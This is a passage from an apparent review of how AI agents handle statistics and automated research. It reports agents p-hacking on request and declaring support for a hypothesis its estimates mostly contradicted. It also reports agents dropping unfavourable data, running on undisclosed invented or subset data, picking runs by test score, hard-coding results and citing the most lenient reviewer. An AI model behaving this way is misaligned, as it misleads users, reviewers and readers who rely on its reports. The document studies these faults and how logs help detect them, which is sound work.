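The refusals are evidence of restraint, but they don't offer much protection against a determined user. Each combination of study, prompt and model had only ten runs, so an agent that resisted in all ten could still have a true failure rate as high as 26% for that combination, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A user can also reword a refused request and try again. If each new wording had a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one of five attempts would succeed 41% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues found the same unpredictability in November, when frontier agents refused to select results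 in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another.

### Why the research design matters

Once the agents started searching, the amount of inflation depended on how much freedom the research design left them. A randomised experiment with one treatment and one outcome leaves very little. To see why, consider what happens when an analyst drops a control variable, such as age, from a regression:

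change in the estimated effect = b × d

Here b is how much the outcome changes with age, and d is the age difference between treated and untreated people that remains after allowing for the other controls.

Suppose a study has 1,000 people, half of them treated, and the outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of age. If the researchers assigned the treatment at random, the difference in mean age between the groups, d, is due only to chance and is typically about 2/√1,000, or 0.063 standard deviations. Dropping age then changes the estimate by about 0.3 × 0.063 = 0.019. The estimate's standard error is also about 0.063, so the change is less than a third of a standard error. This ratio stays about the same in a bigger sample, because d and the standard error shrink together.

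In an observational study, treatment isn't assigned at random, so the treated group might be half a standard deviation older. Dropping age from the analysis then moves the estimate by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is 2.4 standard errors. That one decision would typically give a treatment with no effect a p-value of about 0.02. A bigger sample makes the problem worse, because the age difference stays the same while the standard error shrinks.

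Regression discontinuity designs, which compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election, give the analyst a different kind of freedom. The analyst has to decide how close to the cut-off a case must be to be included, and whether to fit straight lines or curves on either side. If narrowing the window halves the number of observations, the estimate will typically change by about one standard error of the wider window's estimate, even when both estimates are unbiased. An agent that tries many windows can pick the one where chance produced the most favourable result.

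The gain from a search depends on how much the estimates differ between specifications. If an agent tries 100 specifications whose estimates vary independently around an average, the most favourable estimate is typically 2.5 standard deviations above that average. If the standard deviation between specifications is a tenth of the standard error of an estimate, the agent gains only a quarter of a standard error. If it is a full standard error, the agent can get a significant result even when the average estimate is zero. Real specifications overlap, so the gain is usually smaller, but the ranking of the designs should be the same.

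Randomised experiments can still be p-hacked if they have many treatments or outcomes. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, distinguishes slow p-hacking, in which each decision changes the p-value slightly, from fast p-hacking, in which the p-value changes a lot from one analysis to the next. Its example of fast p-hacking is an experiment with 14 nudges to get people to vacuum their couches. If none of the nudges works and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 51%. The blog suggests that slow p-hacking is more common in observational studies, but calls this an unanswered empirical question. Slow p-hacking, which used to take a person days of tedious work, is the kind that agents make much easier.

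### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also satisfy the user without inflating any estimates. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already analysed this question using the same surveys, which covered opinions on matters such as pensions, housing and unemployment support. Each agent completed 20 independent runs with each of three prompts.

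Alizadeh and colleagues separate an analysis into two layers. The design layer consists of the choices about method that determine the estimates, such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which regression to use. The verdict layer turns the estimates into an answer. For example, a researcher might decide in advance that the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant at 0.05. Without such a rule, an analyst with mixed estimates can argue for almost any conclusion.

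One prompt told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, but this had little effect. Both agents' average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

Another prompt, called "confirmatory", told the agents to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The second column of this table shows the average share of a run's estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts.

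| Agent and prompt | Estimates supporting the hypothesis | Verdicts supporting it | Plans with a decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although about three quarters of its estimates still didn't support it. Checking only the estimates would have shown almost no effect from the prompt.

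With the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run. About ten of them were already negative and significant, so the confirmatory prompt only had to change which estimates Claude Code emphasised.

Alizadeh and colleagues describe the estimates as essentially unchanged because the confidence intervals for the two prompts overlap. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a change, and the rise from 18.7% to 26.0% may be real. They also argue that the prompt didn't steer Codex's specifications, since the share of its estimates that were positive and significant fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. But those estimates contradict the hypothesis, so a user who wanted support for it would want that share to fall. Neither change is large enough to explain Claude Code's verdicts.

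#### Missing rules and ignored rules

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that had no explicit rule for reaching a verdict. With the confirmatory prompt, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans lacked such a rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. With the neutral prompt, nine plans lacked one, and two of those nine runs supported the hypothesis.

Missing rules can't fully explain the additional supporting verdicts, because only three more runs lacked a rule with the confirmatory prompt than with the neutral one. With the neutral prompt, both supporting verdicts came from runs without a rule, so none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. With the confirmatory prompt, 18 runs supported the hypothesis but only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it.

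Some of those rules were probably easier to satisfy, since only two of the confirmatory plans required a certain number of significant estimates, compared with six of the neutral ones. Others may have gone unused, because the number of conclusions quoting a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

In one run, the agent adopted a new rule after it had the results, and declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction. If there was no effect, 18 independent estimates would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 760 attempts. But these estimates came from the same surveys and countries, so they would tend to point the same way even if there was no effect. In another run, the agent counted a p-value of 0.10 as support.

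In one sense, Claude Code only did what the prompt asked. But the task's standard rules also prohibited agents from tuning their results, so it presumably had conflicting instructions and followed the user's. The question has no known correct answer, and the 18 verdicts may be right. But only eight of 72 human teams reached the same verdict, and a verdict that depends on what the user asked for isn't evidence about immigration. The experiment covers one question and two agents, and the effect was clear in only one of them.

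### Pressure in the opposite direction

Balani and Panda also tested only how a language model interprets results. They wrote four summaries of results for it to interpret, so it had no specifications to choose from. One summary showed a clear effect, one an apparent effect that was really due to response length, one a null result from a large sample, and one a null result from a sample too small to settle the question. The model interpreted each summary under four kinds of instruction, 30 times each. Another model judged whether the conclusions were right.

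| Summary | Neutral | Strict honesty | Look for significance | Harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Effect of response length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The figures are shares of wrong conclusions. Asking for harsh criticism made the model dismiss a real effect almost every time, for reasons such as the sample size or effects that looked suspiciously uniform. A user who asks an agent to be brutal to avoid flattery may therefore get a different error.

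The 100% figure is odder because most of the wrong answers did not claim the positive effect the user wanted. The prompt asked for signs of significance, but these answers described the small study as a clean or credible null, again treating "not significant" as "no difference".

Balani and Panda write that two combinations account for nearly all the errors, but their table shows 21 wrong answers out of about 88 in a third, the small study under harsh criticism. Some of their p-values are also far too small. For the clear effect, they compare 29 errors in 30 attempts under harsh criticism with none in 30 under neutral instructions, and report p = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵. A binomial test gives this value if the neutral error rate is known to be exactly 0.01%, but 30 attempts can't establish a rate so precisely. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which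 is still overwhelming evidence that the error rates differ.

The judge is a more serious problem. In the two worst combinations, it gave nearly every response two contradictory labels, one for a wrong conclusion and one for the right conclusion in the wrong tone. Each kind of result also had only one summary, so the 30 attempts show how consistently the model misread that summary. Other summaries might give different rates.

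### Patterns in random noise

A user can get a false discovery without applying any pressure. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. The dataset covered five demographic characteristics and six kinds of behaviour, all of which he had generated as random noise.

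Claude Code reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (Spearman correlation of −0.23, p = 0.019). It supported this with a second test comparing people with no formal education to those with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007), and drew a graph.

Claude Code was able to correct for multiple comparisons, but did so only after Kucharski pointed out that it had compared a lot of things. It estimated that it had run about 25 tests. With 25 tests of pure noise at a threshold of 0.05, the expected number of false positives is 25 × 0.05 = 1.25, and the chance of at least one is 72% if the tests are independent. A Bonferroni correction raised the p-value from 0.019 to 25 × 0.019 = 0.475, and Claude Code withdrew the finding. It also discounted the second test because it had picked the two most extreme groups after seeing the pattern.

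Kucharski then asked about the same data in a new session. This time Claude Code found that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, and that screen time was associated with less walking among the young but more among the old. It offered an explanation for each pattern and suggested that public health messages might need to change.

The screen time result is weak even without a correction. The correlations were −0.26 in the youngest of four age groups and +0.17 in the oldest. If each group had about 25 people, the difference between these correlations has a p-value of about 0.15.

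The result for women is harder to dismiss, because its p-value was 0.0001. Multiplying by 25 gives 0.0025, which is still significant. Even if Claude Code had tested all 55 pairs of the 11 variables, the chance of getting a p-value that small from pure noise would be about 0.5%. The result also conflicts with the first session, which concluded that nothing in the same data survived correction. The data may contain a rare fluke that the first session missed, or the second session may have used a test that didn't suit the data or reported a wrong number. Kucharski doesn't say which. A correction for multiple testing works only if the original p-values are right, so someone would have to re-run this comparison to find out.

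### P-hacking in everyday use

Companies now have agents that help staff run A/B tests, which show each user one of two versions of a product at random. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that experimenters want positive results, and that in some sessions the agent went along with this by recommending p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some experimenters had asked the agent to justify excluding a particular date, or to find any week in which the result was significant.

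Removing one day of data can be enough to make a result significant. Suppose a two-week test has a z-score of 1.6 (p = 0.11) and every day counts equally. The worst of the 14 days is typically about 1.7 standard deviations below the average day, and leaving it out raises the z-score to about 2.0 (p = 0.044). There may be a plausible reason for leaving it out, such as a holiday or a technical fault. Extending a test can also produce a significant result. An experimenter who doubles the length of every non-significant test and tests once more at 0.05 will get false positives 8.3% of the time instead of 5%.

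These are randomised experiments, the design that should offer the fewest opportunities for p-hacking. The report doesn't include a count of the affected sessions, so it can't establish how common the problem is. But it shows that agents' refusals can fail with ordinary users as well as with researchers trying to break them.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two agents that carried out open-ended machine-learning research. Seven of the 11 people asked for predictions expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the paper found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results. Both agents began with more marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative findings. This is encouraging, but there were only two projects and neither involved a user who wanted a particular answer, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave when a user does.

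### What a reviewer needs to see

To detect a selected result, a reviewer needs a list of every specification the agent ran, including abandoned ones, across all sessions on the same data. Claude Code could count its tests because they were in the current conversation, but Kucharski's second session had no record of the first. A user could open ten sessions and submit only the best result. The agent's own estimate of "about 25" tests is also less reliable than a log the software keeps automatically.

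That record should also include the prompts. The team behind the A/B testing agent now audits completed sessions for requests and proposals to search across metrics or time windows, exclude data after seeing the results, or extend a running experiment. An auditor who saw only the final code might find one sensible test with a reasonable exclusion and miss the requests and proposals that led to it.

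A full list of specifications isn't enough to reveal a biased verdict. Claude Code's confirmatory runs kept many estimates that contradicted their conclusions, but a reviewer could have read them all without knowing what rule should have applied. The rule has to exist before anyone sees the results, and the reviewer has to apply it to the estimates instead of accepting the agent's conclusion. It is safer for a person to write the rule, since an agent that knows which answer the user wants can write one that is easy to satisfy. Without a rule, the reviewer can give the same estimates to a fresh agent with a neutral prompt and see whether it reaches the same verdict.

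## Automated machine-learning research: selective reporting and overstated results

Two open-source AI agent systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, can carry out a whole machine-learning research project without human help, from the first idea to the finished paper.

Machine-learning papers often report an accuracy without a p-value. Researchers usually split their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing versions of it, and a test set for measuring the accuracy they report. That accuracy is an estimate with chance error, like the 5 mmHg in the clinic trial, and it is fair only if nobody used the test set to decide which version to report. Picking the run with the best test score is the same mistake as picking the analysis with the smallest p-value.

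In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested both systems for four faults: convenient benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection after seeing the results. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any language model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and the correct label, "accept" or "reject", depends on a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers generated the data, they knew how well a legitimate method could perform.

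### Convenient benchmarks

Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of the task, at five levels of difficulty, to serve as benchmarks. They gave the versions meaningless names and listed them in random order, each with a previous best score that was higher for easier versions. The systems had to choose four of them.

When the list of benchmarks included previous scores, AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest level. Without the scores, the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. An easy benchmark makes the accuracy look high but leaves little room to beat the previous best, so this preference isn't clearly an attempt to exaggerate. The figures cover only the 350 of 1,000 research plans in which the system named its benchmarks.

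Agent Laboratory picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. A random choice would select those four about once in 4,845 attempts. Picking the first four is a poor way to choose, but because the list was in random order, it didn't favour any level of difficulty.

### Leaked test data

The researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples to find out whether the systems trained on the test data. A method that always gives the true label would then score only 80% or 70%. A method that scores much higher must have had access to the wrong labels in advance or been scored on different data.

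Each system had 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, scoring 71.0% where the limit was 70%. AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, scoring 80.3%, 97.5% and, in three runs, 100%. But when the researchers inspected the code, they found that the systems had used only part of the data or generated their own, which was quicker. They found no training on the test set. Agent Laboratory's papers didn't mention the changed data in either of the two runs where this happened, and AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too.

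One of those two Agent Laboratory runs used artificial data and scored 66%, which is below the limit, so the problem couldn't be detected from the score. The run that scored 71.0% used only a subset of the test data, and its extra point above the limit may be due to chance. The standard error of a 70% score is about 0.5 points on the full 10,000 test examples, but would be 1.4 points on 1,000. A reader who doesn't know about the subset will think the score is more precise than it is.

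*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that the systems did not peek at test data in any of the 40 runs, although Kasirzadeh said in a short talk that they do.

### Misused metrics

For the third fault, Luo and colleagues created two measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours, and neither is better in principle. The researchers then mislabelled some test examples with many shapes to lower the first score, or some with many colours to lower the second. A system that selected results to make its performance look better would report only the higher score.

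Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where the mislabelling counted against it. When the colour score came first, it reported both scores in 17 runs and only the shape score in three. All three came from the ten runs where the mislabelling favoured the shape score. This is the only hint that it chose the more flattering score, and the difference between three in ten and none in ten could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

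In 16 of its 40 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported neither score and used other measures instead, some of which it had made up. Luo and colleagues found arbitrary choices that the papers didn't explain, but no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system.

### Selection after seeing the results

Both systems try several experiments, and an automatic scorer with access to the test results picks which one to develop or report. To measure the influence of those results, the researchers took 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A scorer that did not use the test data would have made the same choices after the reversal.

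| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials, ten for each project. The published significance test assumes that all 200 are independent, which they aren't, but the rise from 0 to 98 percent is so large that a test is hardly necessary.

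Once the test score has influenced the choice of method, it is no longer a fair estimate of how that method will do on new data. The scorers' choices are still somewhat defensible, since a model with a good validation score and a terrible test score may really be faulty, and a person might drop it too.

Suppose a system tries ten equally good methods, each of which would label 70% of new examples correctly. On a test set of 500 examples, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

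70 + 1.54 × 2.05 = 73.2%

A paper that reports only the best of ten runs will overstate accuracy by about three points, and may also wrongly report that the new method beats a better one. Suppose the new method's true accuracy is 70% and an older method's is known to be 72%. A single run of the new method would beat the older one 16% of the time, but the best of ten would beat it 83% of the time. The standard protection is to choose the method by its validation score and use the test set once. The chosen method's test score will then average 70%, its true accuracy.

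The amount of exaggeration depends on the size of the test set. With the 10,000 test examples in these projects, the best of ten equally good methods would gain only about 0.7 points by chance. Luo and colleagues measured which candidates the scorers picked but did not measure how much this inflated the scores in the finished papers, so the effect could be small in some projects and large in others.

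### Fabricated results and the developers' replies

Shah later described the systems' behaviour more bluntly at a research integrity conference in Vancouver, saying that they fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and that they ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. This account comes from NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report by *Science*.

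NDTV gives no counts and adds that the team had already posted its results. The closest findings in the paper are the undisclosed artificial datasets and the scorers' preference for high test scores. "Fabricated" may therefore mean that the system ran its method on invented data, rather than that it reported an accuracy no code had produced. Either way, a reader who thinks the score comes from the real benchmark has been misled.

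Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such systems already come with disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on the AI Scientist, said its developers weren't recommending that people publish its output as is. He called the system's papers "okay but not great" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

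These replies mostly accept the criticism and leave the checking to the user. That is reasonable if the user can find the faults, but Shah said finding them took a lot of sleuthing.

Statistics can help with only some of these faults. Selection by test score is a statistical fault, and a reader who knows the number of runs can allow for it. An undisclosed subset is partly a statistical fault because it makes the stated precision wrong. Invented data is not a statistical fault, since every calculation on it may be correct. Easy benchmarks limit what a result applies to but don't make the number wrong. The choice of metric is a statistical problem only if it depends on the results, and Agent Laboratory usually chose its metric at the planning stage.

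### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the four faults as a reviewer. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent, as with leaked test data, the researchers planted it by editing existing projects. They always told the model what to look for. In one condition it saw only the paper, and in the other it also saw the code and the logs of every experiment.

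| Fault | Paper alone: faults found | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: faults found | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

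When the reviewer saw only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, no better than chance, and it suspected leaked data more often in projects without leaks than in projects with them. Its accuracy rose to 74.0% when it also had the logs and code. Selection was still the hardest fault to find, and the reviewer missed a third of the cases even when the logs listed the discarded runs.

The paper reports p-values below 10⁻⁷ for the improvement on all four faults, using Fisher's exact test with a Bonferroni correction. The published accuracies give a p-value that small only for leaked data. For benchmark selection, the reviewer went from 115 right answers out of 200 to 145, and Fisher's test on those counts gives about 0.002 before any correction. The test gives about 0.001 for selection after seeing results and about 8 × 10⁻⁷ for metrics. All four improvements still pass a Bonferroni threshold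 of 0.0125, so the conclusion that logs and code help still holds.

However, a journal couldn't reject papers based on this reviewer's flags alone. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a fault, the reviewer, at the average rates, would correctly flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. More than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper written by an AI system, which would at least make it possible to check the flagged papers.

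### Faults in newer agents

The tests of Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 used models that are now old. *Into the Unknown* (2026) evaluated nine recent agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 research problems each. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 had integrity defects, and none met all the criteria scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

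The defects behind the figure of 114 varied a lot, so it should not be read as a count of fraudulent papers. Fifteen papers misreported the results of a baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. Understating a baseline exaggerates the new method's improvement, as does reporting only its best run. Two papers had hard-coded results, meaning numbers written into the program instead of computed. Sixty-three papers failed requirements on originality or the use of earlier literature, which have nothing to do with statistics.

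The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, misreported baselines in 12 of their 45 papers, compared with three of 90 for the commercial models. Both papers with hard-coded results also came from open-weight models. The newest commercial models seem to misreport baselines much less often, but six of the nine agents, including some commercial ones, produced no paper that passed every integrity check.

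### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

Schmidgall also co-led a much bigger experiment, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies between 19 August and 12 November 2026. People chose the broad topics and set the budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents could read each other's work and discuss it in chat rooms. Maier (2026) explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

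In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours. One agent corrected its own headline result because it thought the error shouldn't wait until the end of the project. This was better than the Higgs analysis, in which the agents diagnosed a fault and then wrote 55 pages without fixing it. But the count includes only errors that the agents noticed, so it doesn't measure what share of their errors they corrected.

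The experiment also had a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. A ledger like this can reveal numbers that no code produced, but not whether the code was correct or whether a number was picked as the best of several results.

The finished studies did well in a blind comparison with recent human preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average scores out of ten for 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human ones:

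| Quality | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The two judges were AI models that rated the papers based on their text. The study itself gives good reason to distrust such ratings. Times Higher Education quotes its conclusion that, when evaluation relied on text alone, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the experimental code. A judge that reads only the text can give a paper a high score for its careful tone and detailed methods section even if the code behind it is broken. The judges may also prefer prose like their own. The scores are therefore evidence that agents write papers that look rigorous, but not that the experiments were done rigorously.

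In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the manuscript and also ran the code and data, which exposed flaws that text-only review had missed. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, states that checking important review comments against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases.

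Báo Mới doesn't make clear whether the reversed conclusions were the papers' or the reviewers'. If they were the papers', about half of the disputed studies had the wrong main result; otherwise, about half of the reviewers' verdicts based on reading were wrong. Either case supports running the code, but only the first would count against the studies. Even then, it would not give an error rate for all 936, because the disputed studies had already attracted serious comments.

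### Overstated results in open-ended projects

Overstating a result is easiest to prove when someone knows how good the result could have been. Suppose a human team has found a training method that raises a model's accuracy by ten points, and an agent that hasn't seen it finds one that adds only two. If the agent calls this a major advance in its paper, anyone who knows the human result can see that it isn't, but other readers would have trouble noticing. Finding the weaker method would be a failure of research rather than statistics, and overstating it would be a fault of reporting.

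In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for the model and extra computing credits. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main statistical fault was again an overstated null finding. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had selected by hand or made up, and presented the negative results as substantive findings. Suppose an idea raises true accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 6.3 points, so the improvement will be statistically significant only about 12% of the time. The other 88% of the time,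 an agent that reads "not significant" as "no effect" will wrongly report that the idea doesn't work.

The agents could have afforded bigger tests. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One of the graders, David Africa, also wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agents had disclosed these choices, but disclosing a choice doesn't make it independent of the data. Non-statistical complaints included impenetrable writing and shallow use of earlier research.

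The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, and two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. But the graders had spent months on these questions, which blind reviewers rarely have. Blind review also leaves room for selective reporting, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. The developers of AI Scientist v2 disclosed that they had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of doing so, at least one of the three would succeed 49% of the time.

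The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In dozens of rounds of self-review, they never recommended acceptance. The outside review tools gave conflicting assessments, and the agents gave the most weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. If three equally good reviewers differ only by chance, the highest score will be on average 0.85 standard deviations too high.

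## Who catches the errors: people, people with AI, or AI alone

Human graders rejected both papers from those open-ended projects, but two papers are too few to show whether people are generally better than AI at finding errors, or whether people do better with AI's help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested both questions in a randomised trial with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*.

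### Twelve papers with known errors

The trial took place at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. The organisers formed 103 teams of about three people and randomly assigned each to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as much as the members liked, or to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the paper, the data or the code. They passed the files to ChatGPT and followed its instructions, and the organisers trusted them not to look.

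Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code. It had seven hours to reproduce a few of the published results by running the original code, find errors in the code or data, and propose up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. The organisers used 12 papers with coding errors that they already knew about but hadn't made public, such as wrongly merged datasets and standard errors that didn't match the paper's description.

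| | People only | People with AI | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

In a trial comparing people-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams, the AI-led teams' reproduction rate was 59 percentage points lower than the people-only teams' rate (95% confidence interval 41 to 77), after adjustment for differences between the teams. The AI-assisted teams' rate was 2 points lower, with an interval from 14 points lower to 11 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit from AI assistance on this task, but not a modest benefit or harm.

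Finding errors was much harder than reproducing results. On average, the teams missed 85% of the known errors. People working without AI missed about 78%, people with AI about 82%, and AI-led teams about 93%, based on the adjusted figures. People working without AI did best in this trial, but a paper they had checked could easily still contain a serious mistake.

### Why AI assistance may have hurt

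Teams without AI assistance found significantly more major errors than teams with it, the only significant difference between the two groups across seven main outcomes. A simple comparison of the averages gives p = 0.049. Adjusting for team size, skills, software and event lowers this to 0.006, with an estimated gap of 1.02 errors per team (0.30 to 1.74). A Bonferroni correction for seven outcomes sets the threshold at 0.007, so only the adjusted result remains significant, and only narrowly. Much of the advantage came from people-only teams that worked in the statistics program Stata, who found more major errors than every other group.

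If the effect is real, the obvious explanation is over-reliance, since a researcher who has asked ChatGPT to look for errors may read the code less carefully. The teams with AI found as many errors in data preparation as the people-only teams did, but about 0.6 fewer in the regressions (p = 0.07). Many regression errors are mismatches between the code and the paper, such as a missing control variable, and finding them requires reading both carefully. The teams with AI also found slightly more minor errors, so ChatGPT may have drawn their attention to small faults.

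However, among the teams with AI assistance, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts found more errors, although the difference wasn't significant. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that people without AI may have tried harder because their reputation as coders was at stake. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams recalled giving ChatGPT small tasks and keeping control of the reasoning, but all the participants already knew the trial's results. The trial wasn't designed to separate these explanations, so the cause remains unknown.

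The tools were also primitive by current standards. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. The papers' code was in R or Stata, but ChatGPT could run only Python, so AI-led teams often had to run the code it wrote on their own computers and report the results back to it. Participants described invented reasoning, forgotten context and long debugging loops. A newer reasoning model, o1-preview, was available at the later events but couldn't process files, according to the trial's first working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025). The 37% is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound.

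### Agents that run the code themselves

Current agents can run their own code and read the error messages without a person relaying them. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two such agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. For 211 tasks, people had run the original code three times and got the same answer each time. The other ten were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right response was to report that.

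Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right and every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Most obstacles were mundane, such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code overcame all of them, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks. About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong, which is more worrying than a crash because the user gets no sign of the error.

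These scores are far above those of earlier agents. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested agents on judging how well 112 social science papers reproduced, and Alizadeh and colleagues put the best score at 36.6%. The new scores are harder to compare with the trial's, because SocSci-Repro-Bench excludes papers whose code gives unstable results and uses different papers from the teams'. But running the original code is the same kind of task, and the best agent succeeded on 78% of papers, which is much closer to the human teams' 94% than to the AI-led teams' 37%.

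An agent may also get the right number by remembering the paper or looking it up. To prevent this, Alizadeh and colleagues removed names and titles from the files, and Claude Code could then fully identify only 11.1% of the papers. They also ran Claude Code and Codex on 54 social science tasks from an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. Both agents scored 100% when titles and authors were visible, but without them Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The agents evidently got some of their correct answers in the first case without reproducing the analysis.

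### When the right answer is that it can't be done

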